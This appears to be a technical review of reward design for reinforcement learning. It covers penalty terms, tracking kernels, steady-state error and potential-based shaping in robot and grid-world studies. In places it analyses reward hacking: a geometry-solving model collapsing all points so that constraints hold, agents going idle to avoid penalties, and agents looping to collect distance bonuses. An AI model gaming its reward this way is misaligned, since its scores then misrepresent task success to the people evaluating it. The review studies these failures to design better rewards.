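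The penalty addresses a form of reward hacking in which a model puts all the points in the same place. Many constraints, such as midpoints and equal sides, then hold automatically even though there is no figure. The penalty deducts a point for each degenerate part it detects, up to a limit of 4, which may be too low. By the printed formula, a collapsed figure that satisfied every constraint would still score at least 6 points, more than the non-degenerate figure that meets 14 of 16 constraints. Many problems specify lengths or areas that rule out a complete collapse, but the team doesn't report how often collapsed figures occurred. The solving rate is defined only by the residuals, so it might count some collapsed figures as correct.

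With the bonus and the penalty in place, separate terms solved 41 of the 100 hard problems, and the summed error solved 18. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems. Separate terms also did better when the team used the rewards to weight example answers in supervised training, where the rates were 0.32 and 0.04. But the two rewards also differ in width, which may explain part of the gap. A figure with sixteen residuals of 0.1 is clearly wrong, yet exp(−SSE/10) gives it a reward of 0.98, while the separate terms give it 0.37. The team chose the divisor of 10 because it best spread out the rewards for partially correct answers, but it makes the reward nearly flat close to a solution. A mixture of wide and narrow summed-error kernels would have been a stronger baseline.

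The advantage over the success-only reward is less certain. It is six problems out of 100 on the hard level and about six out of 86 on the school problems, with one training run for each reward. The success-only reward also had no penalty for collapsed figures, so the experiment can't show how much the exponential terms alone contributed.

### Penalties that stop the agent from trying

An agent can abandon a penalty term, but it more often abandons the task, because doing nothing satisfies most penalties. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) studied this on 15 standard simulated control tasks. The reward per step was the task reward, between 0 and 1, minus a weight w times the average size of the agent's actions, also between 0 and 1. With w = 1, uniformly random actions reduce the reward by 0.5 per step. An untrained agent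 therefore gains by moving less, like the robot that stood still when commanded to move at 2 m/s.

With that weight, a standard algorithm often failed to learn the task. In simulations of a finger spinning an object, a two-legged walker running and a "cheetah" running, it reduced its actions and earned little reward for anything else.

Freitag and colleagues address this problem with a two-phase reward curriculum. The agent first trains on the task reward alone, then switches to the full reward once the critic's estimates indicate that the policy has learned the task. The program stores both rewards with every experience, so the old data remain valid after the switch. This avoids the stale rewards that may have disrupted the critic in the tokamak experiments.

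The curriculum helped most at high penalty weights and on tasks where the penalty hindered learning. Agents trained with it also scored higher under the full reward, so the inactive agents had failed to learn, and inactivity was not the optimal policy for that reward. Erasing the networks' weights at the switch between phases removed most of the benefit, while erasing the stored experience made little difference. The first phase therefore seems to help by giving the second a policy that already earns the task reward.

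The method also raised success rates for a simulated mobile robot that had to reach a goal while following a path, holding a speed and moving smoothly. But some policies got worse after the switch, and the result depends on the threshold that triggers it. Switching at a fixed time also beat training on the full reward from the start in the three tasks where it was tested, so the exact timing may matter less than having a first phase. KungfuBot follows the same idea but raises its penalty weights gradually.

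### Giving the task strict priority

A curriculum still needs a final penalty weight, and a good weight for one task can be bad for another. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025), an energy weight of 0.1 worked well when a simulated dog had to walk, but made it crawl when it had to run.

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) replaces the fixed weight with an order of priority. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, introduced it for exploration bonuses such as RND, which can distract an agent from the task. The method looks for the policy π that solves

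maximise J_task(π) + J_bonus(π), subject to J_task(π) = the highest achievable J_task

where J is the expected return from each kind of reward. The bonus may therefore choose only among policies that are equally good at the task.

Nobody knows the highest achievable return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. The first policy trains on (1 + α) times the task reward plus the bonus, so a higher α gives the task reward more weight relative to the bonus. EIPO raises α when the first policy earns less task reward than the second, and lowers it when the first policy earns more.

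Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. They measured the probability that a run with a given method beats a run trained on the game score alone. This probability was 0.49 for a bonus with a fixed weight, which therefore didn't help on average, and 0.65 for EIPO. EIPO also beat a bonus that shrank on a preset schedule, with a probability of 0.59. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell, which suggests that no single schedule suits all games. The gains were less consistent with a different exploration bonus.

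Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, applied EIPO to a robot that should run as fast as possible. Its task reward is itself a product, the forward speed times a Gaussian kernel for running straight, and saving energy takes the place of the bonus. The peak speeds in simulation were:

| Training method | Peak speed |
|---|---|
| PPO, no energy penalty | 2.12 m/s |
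| PPO, eight different penalty weights | 1.37 to 1.64 m/s |
| EIPO | 2.86 m/s |

Every fixed penalty made the robot slower, as expected. Surprisingly, EIPO also outperformed the policy trained without a penalty. A constraint can't raise the highest achievable task reward, so PPO without the penalty must have failed to reach the best policy. Mahankali and colleagues suspect that the changing weight helped EIPO, but they don't test this. On a real robot, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 m/s and a policy trained with a fixed penalty reached about 1.5 m/s. The team considered the faster policies trained without a penalty too unsafe to try.

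Peri and colleagues enforce the same priority with one policy. They compute separate gradients for the task, g_T, and for saving energy, g_E, and remove the part of g_E that points along g_T:

g_E − (g_T·g_E / g_T·g_T) · g_T

A small step in the remaining direction saves energy without changing the task return, to a first approximation. The method also keeps the energy step no longer than the task step. Across ten simulated tasks, it reduced the motors' total torque, the measure of energy use, by an average of 64% compared with ordinary training, while task performance stayed comparable.

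Giving the task strict priority can also rule out sensible trade-offs. Suppose the walking robot could halve its effort penalty from 0.3 to 0.15 by walking 0.05 m/s too slowly, which would lower its tracking reward from 1 to 0.99. This change would increase a weighted sum of the two terms, but a method that truly put the task first would rule it out. Strict priority also wrongly ranks the task above penalties that protect the motors or people nearby. Designers can turn those penalties into hard constraints instead.

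## The error that a smooth peak leaves behind

The Gaussian kernel is flat at its target, so a robot that walks slightly too slowly loses very little tracking reward, and almost any advantage of walking slower outweighs that loss. The best policy under the full reward therefore has a small error that better training can't remove.

### How far the optimum moves

Suppose the command is to stand still, so the robot's speed v is also its error. Let g(v) be the effect of v on everything else the agent is paid for, per step. It might rise with v because stepping slowly forward is easier than balancing on the spot. The agent then maximises

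f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

Near v = 0, the kernel is approximately 1 − v²/σ² and the other effects are approximately g(0) + g'(0)·v. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

v* ≈ g'(0)·σ²/2

With σ = 0.5 m/s and an incentive g'(0) of 0.8 per m/s, the approximate best speed is 0.1 m/s. The exact value is 0.104 m/s if g is a straight line. Even the smallest incentive moves the optimum, because the kernel's slope at the target is zero. Halving the kernel's width reduces the shift to a quarter, and doubling its weight halves the shift.

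The same error appears at walking speed. If the effort penalty in our example rises linearly with speed, from 0 at rest to 0.3 at 1 m/s, its slope is 0.3 per m/s, and the speed that earns the most reward is about 0.04 m/s below the commanded speed.

The exponential kernel exp(−|v|/σ) keeps its slope of 1/σ, here 2 per m/s, right up to the target, so any weaker incentive leaves the optimum at exactly zero. The next table gives the resulting drift in m/s for incentives of constant slope:

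| Incentive per m/s | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | Exponential, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.033 | 0 |
| 2.5 | runs away | 0.054 | runs away |

"Runs away" means that the incentive exceeds the kernel's steepest slope, so the robot speeds up until something else stops it. For the Gaussian with σ = 0.5, this happens when the incentive is above 1.72 per m/s, and the drift grows gradually as the incentive approaches that value. With the exponential kernel, the robot runs away once the incentive passes 2, without any earlier drift as a warning. This kernel also holds the robot at the target only if the robot is already close to it. At an incentive of 0.8, a robot that already moves faster than 0.46 m/s earns more reward by speeding up further.

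The drawback of this protection is a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from +2 to −2. The kink causes no numerical problems for PPO, which doesn't differentiate the reward, but it can affect how the trained agent moves.

### A humanoid that crept forward

The creeping robot in *Beyond Reward Hacking* is a simulated humanoid that Arunabh Bora trained with PPO and a Gaussian velocity kernel (σ = 0.5 m/s). When the robot drifts at 0.2 m/s, the kernel still gives a reward of 0.85. By the calculation above, an incentive of about 1.4 per m/s would be enough to hold the robot at that speed.

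Bora then added a penalty of 1.5·|v| that applies only when the command is zero. This gives the total reward a kink at the target, so the robot should stand still if the incentive to move is below 1.5 per m/s. The measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s, but he doesn't report a measured speed for the original drift, so the size of the improvement is unclear. His results all come from simulation, with one training seed and one continuous line of policies. These limits weaken the evidence that the derivation explains this robot's behaviour, but they don't affect the derivation itself.

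The remaining drift is compatible with the theory, because a standing robot sways. If its speed fluctuates around a mean, it moves backwards some of the time, and the average of |v| no longer has a kink at zero mean speed. With an incentive of 0.8 per m/s and fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, the total reward, including Bora's extra penalty, is highest at a mean drift of about 0.026 m/s. A pointed peak therefore loses much of its advantage at errors smaller than the sway. Exploration noise rounds the peak in the same way during training.

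Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, use both shapes in one reward for the humanoid Digit. The velocity term is exp(−5|e|), which has a pointed peak, when the command is to stand, and exp(−5e²), which has a flat peak, when it is to walk. In simulation, their policy walked slightly below the commanded 1 m/s, as expected with a flat peak and an effort penalty, although they didn't isolate the cause. On the real robot it averaged 1.13 m/s, so the mismatch between simulation and reality caused a larger error than any shift from the flat peak and effort penalty.

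### Errors that remain when the optimum is right

Control engineers call the error that persists after a system has settled its *steady-state error*. Engel and Babuška (2014), in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, measured it for a motorised arm with one joint. The arm had to swing a small weight from hanging straight down to horizontal and hold it there. The quadratic reward at each step was −5 times the squared angle error minus 0.1 times the squared angular velocity. They compared it with versions that replaced the squares by absolute values or square roots, running 50 experiments of 200 trials with each:

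| Reward | Mean steady-state error | Rise time of the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.142 rad (8.1°) | 20 |
| Absolute value | 0.045 rad (2.6°) | 60 |
| Square root | 0.249 rad (14.3°) | not measured, learning unstable |

The agent learned faster at first with the quadratic reward than with the absolute-value reward, but was left with three times the error. Both learning curves settled after about the same time, 136 for the quadratic reward and 142 for the absolute value.

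The error surprised Engel and Babuška because this reward did not penalize holding the arm up. They trace it to the velocity penalty and the discount. Under the quadratic reward, a single step at 10 rad/s incurs a penalty of 10, as much as holding an error of 0.14 rad for 100 steps, which is a whole trial. Under the absolute-value reward, the same fast step incurs the same penalty as one or two steps of that error. With the quadratic reward, an arm that brakes early and stops short can therefore score higher than one that moves fast and reaches the target. Discounting may keep the penalty for the lasting error from ever outweighing the benefit of braking early, as it eventually would without discounting.

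This explains why the error reduces the reward only slightly, but stopping short of the target still isn't optimal. An arm resting there could move closer by a small angle ε. The velocity penalty for this movement is proportional to ε², while the gain in position reward is proportional to ε, so a small enough movement always increases the total reward. The best policy under the quadratic reward therefore ends at the target, and the agent failed to learn it.

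In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) simulated a car that had to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Using the same quadratic reward, a conventional optimiser ended with a spacing error of less than a thousandth of a millimetre and a return of −9.12, while a reinforcement learning agent ended 27 cm off with a return of −9.24. The intended behaviour earned the higher return, so the agent's error was a failure of learning. A flat peak can therefore leave an error without moving the optimum, because it makes the optimum hard to distinguish from its neighbours.

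They also tried an absolute-value reward and two versions with an *integral term*, which penalises the square of the accumulated error. The last column below estimates the undiscounted return that each agent lost through its remaining error, using the paper's weights and assuming that the error stayed constant from step 125 to the end of the 600-step episode:

| Reward | Final spacing error | Return lost |
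|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 27 cm | 0.05 |
| Absolute value | 0.29 cm | 0.03 |
| Quadratic, integral from step 125 | 0.73 cm | 0.05 |
| Quadratic, integral phased in | 0.92 cm | 0.01 |

The errors differ by a factor of about 90, but the losses differ only by a factor of about 5. The agents seem to have stopped improving when only a few hundredths of a point were left to gain. If the reward is steeper near the target, the same loss corresponds to a smaller error.

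### The price of a pointed reward

The absolute-value reward made the car's ride jerky. Wang and colleagues report sharp peaks in how quickly its acceleration changed and, in a second task, in how quickly it turned its wheels to change lanes. They present this as a drawback of absolute values in general, but they changed the error, control input and rate-of-change terms all at once.

The rate-of-change term alone could produce the peaks. A car that raises its acceleration by 1 m/s² receives the same total absolute-value penalty whether it does so in one step or in ten equal steps. With a quadratic penalty, the total is ten times as large for the single step. An absolute value for the spacing error and a square for the rate of change might have given both accuracy and comfort, but the experiments didn't include that combination.

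Engel and Babuška's square-root reward suggests that a peak can be too pointed. The reward's slope becomes infinite at the target, and in some experiments the arm kept oscillating, which they couldn't explain. One possible reason is that this reward, like the exponential kernel, is convex in the error and so favours erratic behaviour.

Adding the integral term reduced the car's error while keeping the smoother quadratic reward. However, summing the error from the start of the episode made training very slow, and it sometimes failed to converge, so Wang and colleagues counted only later errors or gave them more weight. The agent also observes the spacing error, the speed difference and its own acceleration, but not the accumulated error, so the same observation can bring different rewards, which makes returns harder to predict.

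An integral term in a reward also does less than one in a conventional controller, because it acts only during training. A controller with an integrator keeps adding up the error while it runs and pushes harder until the error disappears, even if the load has changed. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) puts the integrator in the controller rather than the reward. The agent receives the integrator's value as part of its state and chooses what to feed into it, and an extra reward term encourages it to use the integrator for steady loads and direct action for quick changes. This needs a larger network output, but the trained controller can then correct for constant disturbances.

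Designers may also be able to drop the velocity penalty that encouraged agents to stop short of the target. Engel and Babuška warn that a very low weight on velocity slows learning. But in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained PPO agents on seven simulated tasks without any velocity penalty, and between 87% and 100% of attempts reached the target at low speed. A reward for position alone can teach braking, since an agent that overshoots loses position reward later. Large velocity penalties hurt performance, and at the highest weight tested, agents never succeeded on two of the seven tasks. The two studies used different algorithms and amounts of training, which may explain the disagreement.

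### A joint that the reward left out

If a quantity has no tracking term, nothing holds it near a sensible value. Bora removed the penalty on his humanoid's waist joint because the penalty came from the settings for a robot that turns at the hips. On rough terrain, the waist then turned to its 45° limit and stayed there for every step.

The logged statistics didn't reveal this. The robot with the twisted waist had a higher reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). The twist may have helped it balance, but a robot stuck in this position can't turn its upper body, and the reward didn't account for that loss.

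The mathematics is the same as for the drift. Without a term of its own, the joint angle q follows the slope g' of the rest of the reward until it reaches a mechanical stop. Adding a penalty −μ(q − q₀)² moves the optimum to q₀ + g'/(2μ), if this angle is within the joint's range. Near its peak, a Gaussian kernel acts as nearly the same penalty, with μ = 1/σ². Bora gave the waist a commanded angle and a Gaussian kernel 0.2 radians wide, so an incentive of 1 per radian would shift the waist by only about 1°.

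*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a related theorem about an agent whose reward includes only some of the things that people value. If the agent's optimisation converges, everything left out ends at its lowest possible value, because the agent takes resources from it to improve what the reward includes. The waist is a weaker case, since an incidental slope drove it to its limit, not competition for a resource.

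Without such a slope, a neglected joint may wander. Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-joint arm to bring its gripper to a given position and angle. The joints could still move in one direction without moving the gripper, and the arm kept moving that way. Its joints stayed within the speed limit in only 9% of time steps, compared with 76% when the reward also specified a target for every joint. Adding a velocity penalty with a weight of 0.001 to the gripper-only reward raised the figure from 9% to 78%, though the penalty was unnecessary when every joint had a target.

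### A pose that no reward could make possible

The target itself can also be wrong. Bora wanted his humanoid to lift one leg and wrote a reference movement by hand. Every joint angle was within its limits, but in the lifted pose the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot holding that pose falls over. He tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each affected the quantity it was meant to change, but none made the robot stand on one leg.

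When the robot can't perform the reference movement and falling carries a large penalty, the best policy is to perform the possible movement that scores closest to the reference. That movement may not make the same contacts with the ground, and here the robot kept both feet down. A different kernel changes which possible movement scores closest, but the robot still can't perform the reference.

Bora's remedy was to check first whether the centre of mass is above the supporting foot. Tilting the support leg by 20° moved the centre of mass about 19 cm, to within 2 cm of where it should be. He then added the repaired reference directly to the joints' target positions, so that the policy only had to learn corrections. Even without corrections, the reference kept the other foot off the ground for the whole movement. But a policy that had to discover the tilt from the reward reached only 1° to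 3° of the required 20°, even though the pose was achievable.

The check suits only slow movements because, as *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) explains, it ignores momentum. A better measure adds the velocity of the centre of mass, divided by a constant ω₀, to its position. For a centre of mass one metre high, ω₀ is about 3.1 per second, so a sideways speed of 0.2 m/s changes the measure as much as a displacement of 6 cm.

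*HuB* (2025), which trains a Unitree G1 humanoid to hold extreme poses on one leg, supports Bora's finding but also shows how a reward can still help. It discards any reference whose centre of mass is more than 20 cm from the centre of the supporting foot. That limit is lenient, since a centre of mass 15 cm to the side is already beyond the edge of most robots' feet. The policy must therefore depart from some references to stay upright, and with a flat peak it loses little reward for doing so. *DTC* (2023), which uses a Gaussian kernel to make a robot follow a planned path for its body, calls this "soft" tracking.

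*HuB* tested four widths for the tracking reward on a pose with the torso stretched out horizontally:

| Width | Success | Position error | Slipping of the support foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | 97% | 68 mm | 104 mm/s |
| 0.3 m | 99% | 90 mm | 107 mm/s |
| 0.6 m | 100% | 83 mm | 81 mm/s |
| 1.2 m | 73% | 224 mm | 55 mm/s |

Wider kernels generally gave a steadier stance, but the widest one let the robot stray too far from the pose. On a high kick, all four widths succeeded at least 99% of the time. Removing the penalty for touching the ground with the wrong foot had a larger effect, cutting success from 100% to 74% on the horizontal pose and to 62% on the kick. In *HuB*'s tests on the real robot, OmniH2O, the earlier controller with fixed widths, stopped lifting the leg altogether in two other poses.

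## Adding guidance without changing the best policy

A kernel that rewards a robot for its body height or its speed competes with every other term in the reward, so the best policy is a compromise between them. *Potential-based shaping* avoids this by rewarding changes. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, as a rating of how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

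F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent therefore gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses about as much when it moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged, even if the potential is a poor measure of how promising the states are.

### The theorem and its proof

Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

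[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state in between appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general formula for T steps, where G is the return without shaping and G′ the return with it:

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not affect the starting state, so Φ(s₀) changes the return of every policy equally. If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. Every policy's expected return then shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change.

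The theorem also has a converse. For any added reward that doesn't have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there is some environment and some task reward for which adding it makes a suboptimal policy optimal. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, and a designer who knows how the environment works may be able to show that it is, but only the potential-based form is safe without that knowledge.

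### Episodes that end

When an episode ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and its size depends on where and when the agent finishes. To keep the guarantee, the designer must set the potential to zero in every state that ends an episode. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credit this condition to a 2017 paper by Marek Grześ.

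An exponential kernel equals 1 at its target, so using it unchanged as a potential would break the condition that terminal states have zero potential. Suppose an agent can finish at a near exit worth 0.5 after 10 steps or at a far exit worth 0.6 after 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards are 0.45 and 0.49, so the far exit is better. If both exits keep a potential of 1, the totals before subtracting Φ(s₀) become 1.36 and 1.31, so the near exit has the higher shaped return.

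Once the designer sets the final potential to zero, the step into the goal earns the goal reward minus Φ(s), the potential of the state just before the goal. If the goal reward is 1 and Φ(s) is 1.8, the agent receives −0.8 for reaching the goal. This doesn't change the best policy, but it can discourage the agent from repeating its first success. Müller and Kudenko therefore require the potential to stay below the goal reward when the agent's value estimates start at zero.

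### The same kernel as a reward and as a potential

Consider an agent one step from a goal that is worth 1 and ends the episode. The designer adds the kernel exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the distance to the goal in steps and ℓ = 10 is the width. One step away, the kernel's value is 0.905. The agent can enter the goal or wait next to it forever, with these returns:

| Shaping | Enter the goal | Wait forever |
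|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Kernel paid at every step | 2 | 90.5 |
| Kernel used as a potential | 0.095 | −0.905 |

If the designer adds the kernel's value to the reward at every step, waiting returns 45 times as much as finishing. Using the kernel as a potential instead lowers both returns by 0.905 compared with no shaping, so finishing still returns 1 more than waiting.

This cancellation also limits which reward terms a designer can convert into potentials. The walking robot's velocity kernel serves as its success reward. If that kernel became a potential, walking at the commanded speed forever would earn no more than standing still forever, and the effort penalty would make standing still the best policy. Velocity tracking must therefore remain an ordinary reward term, while terms such as posture can become potentials.

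### Why a learner notices rewards that cancel

Potential-based shaping rewards cancel over an episode. They lower V(s) and every Q(s, a) in a state by the same Φ(s), so the true advantages and the exact policy gradient don't change. They can speed up learning only because a learner's estimates of these quantities are wrong at first.

Q-learning shows how this works. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), and after each step it moves one entry towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Suppose agent 1 learns from shaped rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero. Agent 2 receives only the task reward but starts with Q₂(s, a) = Φ(s). Since Q₂ = Q₁ + Φ at the start, the errors that drive their updates are equal:

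r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max Q₁(s′, a′) − Q₁(s, a) = r + γ·max Q₂(s′, a′) − Q₂(s, a)

The estimates therefore keep differing by Φ(s) as long as the agents have the same experiences. Both agents rank the actions in each state identically, so they behave alike. Eric Wiewiora proved this equivalence in 2003. In effect, the potential is an initial estimate of each state's value, which learning then corrects.

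The agent's other initial estimates also matter. Müller and Kudenko show that an action's estimate rises after its first trial only if its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial estimate. They tested an agent on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal value of every state as the potential, which is the best possible choice. With initial estimates of −1 or 1, the agent still failed to converge within 100,000 steps. With initial estimates of 0, it learned quickly but took a long time to stabilise, and raising them to 0.01 removed that delay.

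Initial estimates are hard to set in neural networks, so one proposal is to shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to every reward except the last one. Setting b to (1 − γ) times the initial estimate, minus the usual task reward per step, makes good moves look good from the start. In a grid world with a reward only at the goal, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with this choice of b.

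The shift had a side effect when every step gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of zero, it lowers the potential by 20, so ending an episode in any state adds about 20 to the reward. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. This did not happen in Mountain Car, where a neural network learns to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, and the predicted shift gave the best policies there.

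### Matching the potential to the discount

If an agent's value estimates start at zero, a positive shaping reward encourages an action and a negative one discourages it. A potential can produce a shaping reward with the wrong sign even when it ranks all states correctly.

The obvious potential for reaching a goal is Φ = −d. With γ = 0.99, a step away from the goal earns

−0.99(d + 1) + d = 0.01d − 0.99

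which is positive beyond a distance of 99. Standing still earns 0.01d at every distance. The agent would earn more by approaching, but it may settle for retreating if it tries that first.

With Φ = exp(−d/ℓ), a step towards the goal earns

exp(−d/ℓ) · (γ·exp(1/ℓ) − 1)

The distance affects the size of this reward but not its sign. The bracket is positive if ℓ is below −1/ln γ, which is about 99.5 steps for γ = 0.99. Standing still and retreating always earn negative rewards. The next table gives the rewards for single steps that don't end the episode:

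| Potential | Step | d = 10 | d = 50 | d = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −d | towards | 1.09 | 1.49 | 2.49 |
| −d | away | −0.89 | −0.49 | 0.51 |
| exp(−d/10) | towards | 0.035 | 0.0006 | 0.00000003 |
| exp(−d/50) | towards | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| exp(−d/50) | away | −0.024 | −0.011 | −0.001 |
| exp(−d/200) | towards | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.002 |

The limit of 99.5 steps is the width of the optimal value function when reaching the goal earns 1 and nothing else earns anything. The optimal value at distance d is then γ^(d−1), which is also an exponential. A potential with the same width gives a shaping reward of exactly zero for each step towards the goal. A narrower potential rises faster than the discount shrinks it, so each step towards the goal earns a positive reward, while a wider one rises too slowly and makes that reward negative.

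Like that of any narrow kernel, the signal from a narrow potential fades with distance. For γ = 0.99, the reward for approaching from distance d is largest when the width ℓ is about 100d/(100 + d), which is 33 steps at a distance of 50 and 60 steps at a distance of 150. Without discounting, the best width would be about equal to the distance, as for ordinary kernels.

Müller and Kudenko derive a more general form of the same condition. If the potential is the exponential of some score, and the initial estimates match the task reward, then raising the score by δ earns a positive reward whenever γ·exp(δ) > 1. Setting δ = 1/ℓ gives the limit above. They also show that a positive potential that rises linearly must punish small improvements. On a 25-by-25 grid with γ = 0.95, a linear potential from 0 to 1 would punish every approaching step within 28 steps of the goal. They write that these errors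 occur where the potential is low, but their inequality implies that they occur where it is high. Their experiments use an exponential potential, which at this grid size has a width of 14 steps, below the limit of 19.5.

### A shortest path and a straight line

A potential also has to suit the layout of the environment. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on two 9-by-9 grid worlds from the MiniGrid library. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening separates the agent from the goal. In LavaCrossing, a line of lava with one opening replaces the wall, and touching the lava ends the episode. The agent learns with PPO, has no memory, and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around itself. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and episodes last at most 324 steps.

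Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials: minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and minus the length of the shortest path around walls and lava. Both are scaled to −1 at the start. The training program computed them from the full map, which the agent couldn't see. The researchers did 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, ten per condition. They registered the conditions and statistical tests in advance, but added the last ten runs after seeing the other results.

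The main measure is the area under the success curve, which would be 1 for an agent that succeeded from the start. Early deaths are the share of the episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7-by-7, area | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5-by-5, area | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7-by-7, area | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
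| Wall, 5-by-5, area | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Lava, 7-by-7, early deaths | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% |
| Lava, 5-by-5, early deaths | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential raised the area by 0.27 with the larger view and by 0.35 with the smaller one. The first result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499), but the second was clearer (p = 0.007). The unshaped agents soon learned to avoid the lava and later failed mostly by running out of time. In 88% of those episodes, they never got past the lava line. The shortest-path potential addresses this problem because it guides agents through the opening. The straight-line potential often points into the lava and gave no detectable benefit.

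Both potentials increased early deaths because the potential is set to zero in final states. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava gives an immediate shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal, but an agent in early training hasn't learned this yet. Lowering the potential of the cells next to the lava made no measurable difference.

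A positive potential such as exp(−d/ℓ) would reverse this effect, because stepping into lava would then reduce the reward by Φ(s). Stepping into the goal would also reduce the reward by Φ(s), so the goal reward would have to be larger. The study didn't test a positive potential on LavaCrossing.

### A bonus without the refund

As a control, Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded agents for every move that reduced the straight-line distance but did not penalize them for moving back. This bonus uses the same distance information as the straight-line potential, but none of the 20 agents trained with it learned either task.

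Stepping back and forth between two cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 per round trip. Repeated forever, this loop has a discounted value of up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, which is roughly the same as reaching the goal. The trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode. An early bicycle-riding agent also circled to collect its bonus. With potential-based shaping, the two-cell loop would earn at most about 0.06, and it would have no lasting benefit because the shaping terms cancel, as the proof shows.

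### Loops that remain unexplained

Some agents moved in loops even with a proper potential. On SimpleCrossing with the small view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten unshaped runs did. The straight-line potential also slowed learning there, by a smaller but statistically significant amount (p = 0.002).

Negative potentials give an agent a small reward for every step spent away from the goal, because discounting brings the next state's potential closer to zero. In the three failed runs, the undiscounted reward was 2.51 to 2.77 for an episode that ran out of time and 2.11 to 2.14 for one that reached the goal. PPO learns from short stretches of an episode, so it could plausibly learn to wait instead of reaching the goal.

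Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turns the reward for waiting into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average share of test episodes with loops didn't fall (47%, compared with 41% before the change). The reward for waiting therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The critic may be the cause. With shaping, it must predict V − Φ, and Φ depends on the agent's position on a map that the agent can't see. If the critic predicted this difference perfectly, PPO's advantage estimates would be the same with and without shaping, but the agent's small view makes the difference harder to predict. The automatic rescaling of rewards during training could also be the cause. The study tested neither explanation, and ten runs per condition are too few to measure how often the failure occurs.

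None of this contradicts the theorem. The cancellation holds for every sequence of states, including for agents that only partly observe them. The study kept the ordinary potential when time ran out, which leaves a remainder of at most 4% of the largest potential. The looping agents failed to learn the best policy, which under this reward is still to reach the goal.

### Posture terms for a running humanoid

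*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested potentials on a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid. The basic reward includes terms for tracking the commanded velocity and turning rate, and penalties on quantities such as torque. Three additional Gaussian kernels reward an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres and regular leg positions. The team trained with PPO ten times without these kernels, ten times with them added directly to the reward, and ten times with them used as potentials.

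Potentials made learning only slightly faster. Their main benefit was consistency. The variance of the final basic reward between runs was 0.95 with potentials, compared with 1.91 when the kernels were added directly to the reward and 2.03 without the kernels. The team also varied the weight of each kernel from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the kernels were added directly, large weights made the robot give up basic reward to maintain its posture. The upright term did the most damage, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The results with potentials changed much less.

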